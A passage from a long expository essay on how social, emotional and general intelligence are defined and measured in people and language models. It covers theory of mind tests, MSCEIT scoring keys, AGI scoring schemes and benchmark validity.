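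| What the reply should achieve | 8.22 | 7.47 | 7.35 | 7.68 |
| Strategy for the reply | 6.99 | 6.80 | 7.69 | 7.11 |
| Reply written without an analysis | 5.94 | 5.28 | 4.47 | 6.40 |

Gemini and Claude were clearly better than the student at explaining the other person but slightly worse at choosing a strategy. Of the eight models tested, Qwen scored highest on strategy and lowest on replies. Gemini and Claude were therefore above this student's level if social intelligence means judging motives and feelings correctly, but no model was above it if social intelligence means getting along with others.

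Full marks require steering the conversation, so a polite, sensible reply that leaves the other person in charge gets only 5. Raters who valued restraint might have ranked the student and the models differently. The mix of situations also matters, because the models' analyses were better when the other person openly tested the user's worth or commitment than when the message was vague, ambiguous or sarcastic. A benchmark made up mostly of sarcastic remarks could have shown a smaller lead for the models, or none.

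### Moving the goalposts

People who think that models have theory of mind sometimes accuse critics of changing the definition whenever a model passes. The history gives some support to this accusation. After models passed false-belief stories, critics altered the stories, for example by making a bag transparent so that its contents were visible. Later tests required models to act on their predictions, and then to plan. Hu and colleagues themselves compare the research to "Whac-a-Model with changing hammers".

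According to Kosinski, either theory of mind has emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it in people. Hu and colleagues reply that neither has to be true. To test whether an animal or a child recognises itself in a mirror, researchers put a red dot on its forehead and see whether it reaches for the dot. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, and the test could still work for children, who have no such program. This reply is reasonable, but critics who use it need evidence that the model is like the robot. Otherwise, they could dismiss any success in the same way.

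Revising a test is a correction if the critic can say what the test failed to cover without mentioning who passed it. The original popcorn story can't distinguish a model that follows what Sam knows from one that repeats the label, which would be a weakness even if every model failed. Some psychologists doubted such tests long before language models could pass them. Bloom and German published *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test of theory of mind* in 2000.

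Revision is evasive when critics hold models to a standard that they don't apply to people. People also make more mistakes when the bag is transparent, and nobody concludes that they have no theory of mind. A critic who demands a perfect score from a model should explain why people don't need one. Critics are also being evasive when they reject a test without saying what result would convince them, because then no model can pass.

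Riemer and colleagues' definition does fairly well by these standards, although they thought of it after seeing models play rock-paper-scissors badly. It states exactly what perfect play is, and they reported that DeepSeek-R1 came close to it against simple opponents. Testing the model against opponents who react was a fair extension, because adapting to others includes adapting to people who change what they do. But Riemer and colleagues assume that people act on their own predictions, and their main experiments compare the models with a computer program instead of people.

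Defenders of the models can change their criteria after seeing the results too. If they count every pass as theory of mind and blame every failure on the wording, the length of the story or a missing fact about plastic bags, no result could count against their view. They can avoid this by saying in advance which difficulties lie outside theory of mind and testing those separately. Pi and colleagues did part of this when they checked whether GPT-4's problem was with transparency. They found that it wasn't, and they considered the remaining explanation part of theory of mind.

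## Emotional intelligence and general intelligence

Psychologists also disagree about how to define emotional intelligence and general intelligence, but the two disagreements affect different steps in designing a test. For emotional intelligence, the hardest step is deciding which answers are right. A test of general intelligence can include many questions with undisputed answers, such as sums, and researchers argue instead about which abilities to include and how much each should count.

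### Ability or personality

In 1990, the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use this information to guide thought and action. Psychologists who accept this definition test emotional intelligence much as they test IQ, with problems that have better and worse answers.

Under a trait definition, emotional intelligence is part of personality. It consists of people's emotional habits and how they see their own emotional skills, so researchers measure it by asking them to rate how well statements describe them. Some definitions are broader still. Kang and colleagues quote a 1995 definition by Goleman that includes zeal and persistence.

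Someone who knows how to calm an angry customer but usually loses her temper could do well on an ability test of emotional intelligence and badly on a trait questionnaire. The correlation between the two kinds of test is low for tests that share a name. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* reports that it is often close to zero, and *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* puts it at about .20 to .40.

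O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, count more than 30 widely used tests and advise researchers with no preference to start with a trait questionnaire. They say ability tests tend to be less reliable and only weakly predict outcomes such as job performance. But a trait questionnaire would show only how a language model describes itself, so ability tests are the more natural choice for AI research, though they also need an answer key.

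### Keys from the majority and from experts

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Mayer, Salovey and Caruso first proposed a majority key, which gives an answer credit equal to the share of people who chose it. They reasoned that emotional expressions evolved as signals that people in general can read. They later recommended an expert key, which instead uses the share of emotion researchers who chose the answer.

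Suppose that in a test item, Ana's brother cancels their holiday the day before they leave. Ana says "It's fine" and changes the subject. The question is what she is most likely to feel.

| Answer | Chosen by the public | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 55% | 10% |
| Disappointed | 35% | 80% |
| Relieved | 10% | 10% |

Someone who answers "disappointed" scores 0.35 under the majority key and 0.80 under the expert key. If only the most popular answer counted, "disappointed" would be wrong under the majority key and right under the expert key. Critics objected to the majority key partly because test-takers can't score higher by noticing something that most people miss.

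Real items rarely divide people this sharply. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the MSCEIT to 729 people in Belgium and scored their answers with both of the test's scoring keys. On 12 of the 141 items, the two scores were unrelated or went in opposite directions. But the two scores for whole sections of the test correlated at .94 to .99, so changing the key would hardly change who scored highest.

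The public may be good at judging emotions, or the items may be too easy to need an expert. Fiori and colleagues found more support for the second explanation, because the test was much better at distinguishing among people of low ability than among people of high ability. On 43 of the 50 items about faces and pictures, the most common answer was that the emotion was not present at all, so a person who noticed very little could do well on them.

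An expert key also has problems, since experts could disagree about the answer only because they have different goals in mind. Fiori and colleagues give the example of someone who hides his anger when his boss criticises him. This is a good response if he wants to stay on good terms with the boss, but perhaps not if he wants to protect his self-esteem.

Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, prefer to base the scoring key on a theory of emotion. In one item, John is trying to listen to an interesting talk, but his neighbour keeps asking him questions. The theory predicts irritation because the neighbour is in the way but means no harm, and John can cope. Basing the key on a theory makes the reasoning behind it public, but theories differ on which features of a situation matter, and a theory can be wrong.

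For the new edition of the MSCEIT, described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) gave eight researchers a summary of the evidence and had them discuss their disagreements. They discarded six of the 159 items for lacking a clear answer. Some of the new items also specify the emotional outcome the response should achieve, which deals with the problem of the angry employee. The drawback of this method is that the test covers only problems whose answers the experts could agree on.

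### Language models take the tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five ability tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of the people who took the tests in the developers' original trials. None of the tests defined the correct answer as the one most people chose.

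| Test | What it asks | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | What someone in an upsetting situation should do | Expert judgment | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Which emotion a situation would cause | Theory of emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone is feeling | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | What you would think when upset at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
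| GECo Management | What you would do when someone at work is upset | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model scored above the human average on every test. The significance tests counted repeated runs as separate test-takers, as Qi and colleagues did with NICE. But even if each of the six models is counted only once, each gap is at least about nine times its standard error.

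The human scores need more caution, especially on GECo Regulation. People choose two of four thoughts, of which two are helpful and two harmful. They get one point for both helpful thoughts, half a point for one of each, and nothing for both harmful ones. Of the six possible pairs, one is worth a point, four are worth half a point and one is worth nothing, so random guessing averages

(1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 0.5.

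People scored 56%, hardly better than guessing. This may be because the test asks what they *would* think rather than what would be best to think. In one item, your boss ignores your success on a big project and complains that you neglected other work. Someone who admits she would blame herself loses marks, even if she knows that this doesn't help. GECo Management also asks people what they would do. The models led people by 30 points on each of these two tests, their largest leads on the five tests. Some of that lead may reflect the difference between knowing a good response and giving it, which is close to the difference between ability and trait definitions of emotional intelligence.

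The models' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the GECo Management test to 97 adults recruited online, the adults averaged 54%, compared with the earlier group's 45%. This reduces the models' lead from 30 points to 21.

The models may also have seen some items in training, since the full item lists for three of the tests are available online. But they scored highest on GECo Regulation, whose items are copyrighted and less freely available, so memorization is unlikely to fully explain their scores.

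With these keys, the results are good evidence that the models' answers agree with experts and with current theories of emotion. Schlegel and colleagues similarly conclude that the answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. The scores are weaker evidence about how a model would treat an upset customer, because ability tests predict behaviour only weakly even in people. The scores also can't show that the theories are right. If the theory behind the STEU is wrong about regret, a model that has learned the theory will score higher on the regret items than a person who understands regret better.

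In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new items for all five tests and decided which answers were correct. Altogether, 467 people took an original test and its new version. Their average scores were almost the same, at 62% on the original items and 63% on the new ones, but scores on some individual tests differed widely. On the STEM, people scored 69% on the original items and 93% on the new ones, while on GEMOK-Blends they scored 68% and 47%. The new GEMOK-Blends items may have been harder, or ChatGPT-4 may have marked some wrong answers as correct, and it is impossible to tell which from people's scores alone.

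The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the original tests measure emotional intelligence. They correlated at only .32 on average with another test of emotional intelligence, not much more than their .24 correlation with a vocabulary test.

### When a language model is the judge

Samuel Paech released EQ-Bench 3 in 2025. In some tasks, models play a part in scenes such as a family argument or a dispute at work, and write down what they and the other characters think and feel before replying. In others, they analyse a conversation. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original version, then compares two models' answers on eight criteria without an answer key, and the results determine each model's Elo rating.

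The criteria include empathy, depth of insight and "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene". They don't specify when to comfort someone and when to tell them they are wrong, so the judge decides. The last criterion, "Overall EQ", is even vaguer.

A language model judge can mark free conversation, which the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used can't, and grading a model costs about $10 to $20. Paech warns in the EQ-Bench 3 documentation that a single judge may be biased and that the benchmark "does not aim for an absolute definition" of EQ. A high rating therefore means that one language model preferred the answers. In the documentation's sample results, Mistral Medium 3 gives itself 83.7 out of 100 and an older Mistral model 76.8. It may well be the better model, but scores from a different judge would be stronger evidence.

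*AttuneBench* instead has people talk to a language model and report their own feelings and preferences, which other models then try to match. The developers of the MSCEIT considered a similar method but rejected it because it works only for some questions and some people react in unusual ways. The second objection is weaker for a chatbot, since an unusual user still wants the chatbot to understand her. But she may misjudge her own feelings or prefer flattery to good advice.

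AttuneBench also combines its scores into a total, with 24% for recognising emotions, 49% for evaluating responses and 27% for overall judgments of the conversation. According to its website, readers should not rely on this total alone, because different models lead on different parts. This advice is easier to follow when choosing a chatbot than when the total is supposed to show whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence.

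### Three definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Companies, investors and governments have reasons to care whether it has arrived. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) warns that the lack of a clear way to measure it encourages subjective claims and may hinder responsible governance.

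In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

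In an example with two environments, whose programs are 3 and 5 bits long, the weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. Agent A gets 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one, while agent B gets 0.6 and 0.9. A's score is about 0.116 and B's is about 0.103, so A counts as more intelligent, even though B does far better in the complicated environment.

As with the reward-based definition of social intelligence, the result depends on the weights, which here depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a simple environment. Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program for each one.

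François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. A program also gets less credit for skills its designers built in, and more for tasks unlike any it has encountered. By this definition, being good at calculus is weak evidence of intelligence in a model trained on millions of calculus problems.

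Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count such a skill in full. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, however it acquired its abilities. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and many narrower abilities below those.

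### How GPT-5 scored 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. They scored two models, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
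| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth. They don't come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such choices separately, because the evidence for the theory doesn't support those choices.

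Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would still get nine points from those two abilities. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44% if storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and would rise to 63% if storing memories didn't count.

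No set of fixed weights fully answers Reynolds's objection, because strength in one area can always make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore changes the way the scores combine. It points out that a person with an extreme weakness in one area usually has serious difficulties overall. A generalised average can reflect this:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

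Each s is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. The smaller p gets, the more a low score pulls down M.

When p is 1/2, GPT-5 scores 49% and GPT-4 scores 15%, so the ratio between their scores rises from about two to about three. As p approaches zero, both totals approach zero because both models scored zero on storing memories. The same results can therefore place GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, slightly less than halfway, or close to zero, depending on p.

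The right value of p depends on whether one ability can compensate for another. A model that can't store memories can sometimes search its notes instead. Reynolds calls this faking persistence, but an employer may not mind if the work gets done. People with severe amnesia also rely on notes, and we don't usually say they lack general intelligence.

Even the ten scores depend partly on the assessor's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than provide a fixed set of questions, and say that anyone can assess a model by hand or use the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from leaked test items, but two assessors could pick different questions for the same ability and reach different totals.

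### Where social ability belongs

The ten abilities don't include emotional or social intelligence. Theory of mind appears only as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, alongside deduction, induction, planning and adaptation. If the five parts counted equally, it would make up 2% of the total. But Mayer and colleagues argue that emotional intelligence is a broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on the same level as verbal or mathematical ability. So researchers who start from the same theory can disagree about which abilities belong on the list.

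Google DeepMind's 2026 framework gives social ability a more prominent place. Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology and neuroscience to list ten abilities, including social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking). The list, as the blog softwareengel reproduces it, defines social cognition as processing and interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations.

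This definition covers both understanding and acting, as Edward Thorndike's did in 1920. It leaves open who decides what is appropriate, so anyone who builds a test from it will need an answer key and face the same choices as the MSCEIT's developers. Google DeepMind left much of the test-building to others. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework together with a public competition to build the tests.

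Legg is one of the authors of this framework, 19 years after he proposed a definition that didn't mention human abilities.

### Should machines have a human report card?

The main objection to applying a list of human abilities to models is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. Psychologists identified the broad abilities by finding tests on which the same people do well. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word pairs well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. Models' scores on the same tests may not follow the same pattern.

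GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. We would hardly expect this pattern in a person, who has to store a great deal in memory to learn calculus. A model learns its mathematics in training and may be unable to add to it afterwards. Speed is also an odd thing to score in a model, because the same model runs faster on better hardware.

The parts of emotional intelligence may also be less closely related in models than in people. Mayer and colleagues expect them to correlate at about .60 or more in people. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, report that emotional intelligence in models divides across perception, cognition and interaction.

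An IQ test can use a few tasks to estimate ability on many others because people who do well on some tend to do well on the rest. If two abilities correlate at .80 in people, a score on one accounts for 64% of the variance in the other. If they don't correlate in models, a score on one accounts for none of it, and a test that samples enough tasks for people would sample too few for models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that evidence from people cannot show that an adapted test measures the same thing in a machine.

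Defenders of the human list can reply that it makes the claim understandable. A reader can at least question the statement "This model can do 57% of what a well-educated adult can do", whereas a score on an ability found only in language models would mean little to most people. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

A list based on models would also leave out any ability on which every model scored zero, because statistical methods identify abilities from differences in scores. Storing memories could be one such ability, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for it. A list based on people includes it, so it shows that these models lack it.

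The reply works better for the ten separate scores than for the total. Knowing that GPT-5 couldn't store long-term memories is useful whether or not its abilities are organised like a person's. But the total of 57% depends on how the ten scores are weighted, so it isn't literally the share of human abilities that GPT-5 had. A score of 100% also doesn't quite match the level of an ordinary educated adult, because the sample questions include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of well-educated adults would get both wrong.

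## Whether measurement needs an agreed definition, and what can stand in for one

Psychologists have disagreed about social intelligence since 1920, and AI developers are unlikely to wait for them to agree before testing models. Researchers can proceed in at least four ways. They can write down a definition before building a test, or start from a rough idea and revise the definition and the measurements in light of each other. They can also define a construct by how scores on it should relate to other scores, or drop the construct and report only how well models do particular tasks.

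### Defining the construct first

Wallach and colleagues want an explicit definition before anyone writes annotation guidelines or scoring code. Their best argument is that someone will have to decide what counts even without one. For example, to measure "regurgitation", which is when a model reproduces pieces of its training data, someone has to decide whether a matching passage must be 30 or 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and whether a translation counts. Copyright and privacy disputes can depend on the result, so authors and lawyers should be able to challenge these choices without reading the code.

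A definition also gives readers something to check the tasks against. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare broad benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is one of their two main examples. They argue that the tasks in such benchmarks tend to reflect what data the creators could easily get, not a theory of the ability. They also think that no finite dataset can measure a general ability apart from any context, so a better definition of "language understanding" would show the gap between the tasks and the ability but would not close it.

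Researchers may not know enough to define something well until they have measured it, which is an objection to requiring a definition first. Wallach and colleagues accept that researchers often go back and forth, changing the definition when the test runs into practical problems. That is a sensible reply, but it makes the first definition provisional without explaining how to improve it. If annotators can't score an item, a team could change the definition or drop the item, and the two choices might lead to different results.

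### Letting measurements correct the definition

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used a private standard "without any agreement or reference to one another". In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists went on to develop a shared scale without starting from an adequate definition of temperature. NYU lecture notes of the same title quote Halley's complaint from Chang's book.

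They faced a circular problem. A thermometer works because a liquid expands as it gets warmer. To check that it expands evenly, you have to compare its expansion with the true temperature, and for that you need a thermometer you already trust. NYU's notes also give the readings of three thermometers, all set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
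| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A strict follower of Bridgman would say that these thermometers measure three different quantities. Most physicists kept looking for one.

Scientists developing the thermometer began with the sensations of hot and cold. Early instruments matched these sensations often enough to seem believable, so scientists could then use the instruments to correct them. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading both times. Scientists then looked for events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried boiling, but water in a very smooth vessel can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils. The temperature of the steam above the water turned out to be steadier.

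In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that two thermometers of any good type should agree all the way up the scale. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test, while air thermometers did well.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it. At first they don't need exact values, only measurements that can be put in order, according to *Digital Sand* (2020), which applies Chang's idea to sensors that detect sand in the flow from wells.

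Social intelligence has some clear cases to start from. Hardly anyone would say that laughing at a grieving colleague is better than consoling her. Beyond such cases, even the ranking of people or models is in doubt. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different values for how much hotter one bath is than another, but they rank the baths in the same order. In SocialGym, the smallest model came last overall but first in three of the games. Tests of social intelligence for people have often correlated so weakly that someone near the top on one could easily be near the bottom on another.

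Measuring social intelligence differs from measuring heat in two further ways. First, publishing a benchmark can change the models it tests, because developers may train on it, whereas publishing the boiling point of water doesn't change it. Second, researchers defining social intelligence have to decide whether it includes good morals, a question that doesn't arise for temperature. Better measurements could show that moral judgement is unrelated to reading emotions, but they couldn't show whether a socially intelligent person has to be good.

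A defender of iteration can reply that conflicting results are useful too. In the 18th century the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, and concluded that heat and temperature are different. Researchers could similarly split social intelligence into understanding and acting, and improve the tests of each. This seems the most promising way to apply Chang's idea, although the low correlations between theory of mind tasks suggest that understanding may need splitting as well. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a hypothesis that AI systems have stable underlying attributes. If that hypothesis is false for social intelligence, repeated correction may never converge.

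### Defining a construct by its predicted relations

Cronbach and Meehl instead gave a construct meaning by placing it in what they called a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe. Two researchers who worded their definitions differently could still work together if they accepted the same predictions.

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher, recommends this approach for AI in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. For reasoning, the work would go in four steps:

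1. List the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles, and predict how reasoning relates to other abilities. It should go with working memory, for example.
2. Build a test of each task, and check that independently written tests of the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether it correlates with other scores as predicted.
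4. If it doesn't, revise the tests or the predictions.

This is easier with language models than in psychology, where a researcher can hardly ask the same volunteers to take fifty tests.

*The Measurement Revolution?*, by the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), compares such a network to a set of restrictions, each of which narrows the range of plausible measures without necessarily leaving only one. Suppose there are 20 candidate tests of social intelligence. Twelve correlate with recognising emotions, seven of those don't mainly measure vocabulary, and three of the seven also predict which chatbots customers complain about. Researchers would have cut the 20 tests to three without agreeing on a definition of social intelligence.

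The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have networks detailed enough to identify a single construct. He also thinks correlations can't establish validity, because a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that easy testing makes richer networks possible. He adds that a real cause would produce correlations, so a test that lacks the predicted ones is suspect even on Borsboom's view. This argument supports using networks to reject tests, but it gives less reason to trust a test that passes.

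Questionnaire scores can fit a theory and still mislead about behaviour. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes work by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated much as theory predicts, for example at .47 between sexism and racism. But the models' rankings by questionnaire didn't match their rankings by behaviour on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Detecting this mismatch requires a network that includes predictions about behaviour as well as relations between questionnaires.

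When a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually suspect the test before the theory, because AI researchers have little experience of validating tests. That makes sense for reasoning, which has a well-developed theory in psychology. But the theory of social intelligence is hardly better developed than its tests, and a researcher who always blamed the test would never find out that the theory was wrong. Researchers with different ideas of social intelligence would also write different networks, but they would then be disagreeing about predictions, which data can at least count against.

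### Reporting only the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a number that its procedure defines. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled people need, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try the same ones. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes is

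P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the chance of success is 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one. METR chose a 50% threshold, but with an 80% threshold the same model's horizon would be about 24 minutes. Both figures are valid if readers know which threshold was used.

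People can use such a number without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Raji and colleagues make a similar point about early benchmarks for speech recognition and machine translation. From the 1980s, researchers in these fields shared training data and had a common referee score their systems, so they could check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year. The tests were close to the tasks users wanted done, and counting wrongly transcribed words doesn't require a theory of language understanding.

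Problems arise when someone uses a model's scores to make claims about other tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon in software won't necessarily settle half of the disputes between neighbours that take a mediator two hours. Reynolds illustrates the problem with legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. A model that answers them well may be good at legal reasoning, or just good at answering questions about a text it has been given. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, and they imply different results only when the model has to find the law itself, so adding more questions of the same kind can't show which is right.

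A user who cares about only one job can test that job without an agreed definition of the ability behind it. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that samples its own research requests and counts the errors in the final memos. The firm learns whether its system works without having to decide whether the model has legal reasoning ability.

Three kinds of claim still need a construct, or something that does the same job: predictions about tasks unlike the ones tested, explanations of why a model does well at many tasks at once, and statements that a model is "socially intelligent". People can still disagree about what to measure after dropping the construct. For example, a complaint could count as resolved when the customer gets a refund, stops writing or feels fairly treated. A chatbot that wears people down would do well if the test were whether they stopped writing.

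### Is a clear statement of each definition enough?

Benchmark authors can clearly state the definition they use even if researchers haven't agreed on one. Whether that is enough depends on what people want to do with the scores.

For comparing models on one benchmark, it is enough. A reader who knows what NICE counts as social intelligence can understand what it means for one model to outscore another, even if she would have defined the term differently. It isn't enough for combining scores from different benchmarks. A temperature in Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, but no such formula connects a percentage on NICE with a rating on Social Arena, and writing clearer definitions won't produce one. (Agreement wouldn't guarantee one either, since Social Arena's own rankings change from one kind of scene to another.)

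Authors can also score models under several definitions and check which conclusions hold under all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Qwen3.6 Plus under all three historical definitions applied to NICE earlier, so the choice among them does not change how those two models rank. Dell and Rambachan point out that AI makes it easy to draft and apply many versions of a definition. A team could try ten and publish only the one that favours its model, so it should report all of them or choose one before seeing the results.

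Another team can reproduce a benchmark with new items even if it thinks the benchmark's definition is a bad one. Besides the definition, though, it needs the published filters, annotation rules and scoring code, because these can exclude cases that the definition allows, like the lunch scene in Social Arena.

Clearly stated definitions most often fall short when people interpret the scores. As with the Army intelligence tests that Boring discussed, the public will tend to take a familiar word in its ordinary sense. People who read that a model has high social intelligence will probably imagine a tactful person, however the appendix defines the term. Specialists can do without an agreed definition if they read the one provided, but a narrower name would help everyone else more than a longer definition. For example, "ranking responses to everyday situations as Chinese experts do" is an awkward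 name for a score, but it is hard to misread.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess partly with benchmarks. A regulator has to classify each model one way, so it must choose a definition even if researchers never agree on one. Its choice would make decisions consistent, but it wouldn't show that the definition was right. The shared vocabulary that Quesque and colleagues drew up for mental states would help a regulator explain what it meant, but not choose a test.

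### What benchmark authors can do now

Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from their review. They ask authors to define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative items, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for the benchmark leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Each recommendation has a checklist. Authors may skip items, but Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each item skipped.

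The checklist covers four of the five steps that matter most for a contested construct. The missing step is for authors to say in advance what would count against their claim.

| Step | How a social intelligence benchmark might do it |
|---|---|
| State the scope and exclusions | "We test one-to-one text conversations between adults at work. We leave out groups, humour and long friendships." |
| Report the parts separately | Give one score for reading feelings and another for writing replies |
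| Vary the method | Use the same situations with fixed options and with free replies, and more than one judge |
| Say what would count against the claim | "If our scores follow reading comprehension as closely as they follow other social tests, we won't claim a separate ability." |
| Limit the claim | "Annotators preferred this model's replies in these scenes." |

When a construct has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what it is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. An equivalent for social intelligence might be that agreeing with everything a user says isn't tact. Annotators would then at least know not to count a flattering reply as tactful.

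They also advise testing extra demands, such as a strict answer format, separately. Benchmark authors can check whether a model can produce the format with easy content, and allow it to try again. Otherwise a low score might reflect a formatting error, such as a misplaced bracket. Sampling can distort a score in less visible ways. Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so it uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers. Similarly, a social test that uses only polite characters might not predict how a model will handle rude ones.

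In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that scores for subjective judgements reflect how much people differ, but NICE rewards only exact agreement with a single answer. NICE could also report how closely a model's choices match the spread of human answers, which would penalise a model less for an answer that 40% of people gave than for one that nobody gave.

A number and a rule make it easier to say what would defeat a claim. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, the law firm will accept serious errors in at most 3% of final memos, and it tests 200 requests of each type. One error in 200 supports the claim, because the true rate is probably below 2.35%. With two errors, that upper limit rises to 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved even though the observed rate is only 1%, and eighteen errors defeat it. The unresolved category is useful because teams are tempted to count any result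 that isn't clearly bad as a success. Reynolds also advises writing the rule before looking at the final test data.

Evidence that such steps improve benchmarks is thin. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K to illustrate it, not to test whether it works. Their example shows that the checklist's questions can reveal real weaknesses, such as the lack of an error analysis. They also note that other researchers later sorted the errors on GSM8K into types and used these to improve models. Other evidence shows directly that particular faults matter. For example, answer formats made some benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study unusable. None of this shows that teams who follow the checklist produce scores that predict behaviour better.

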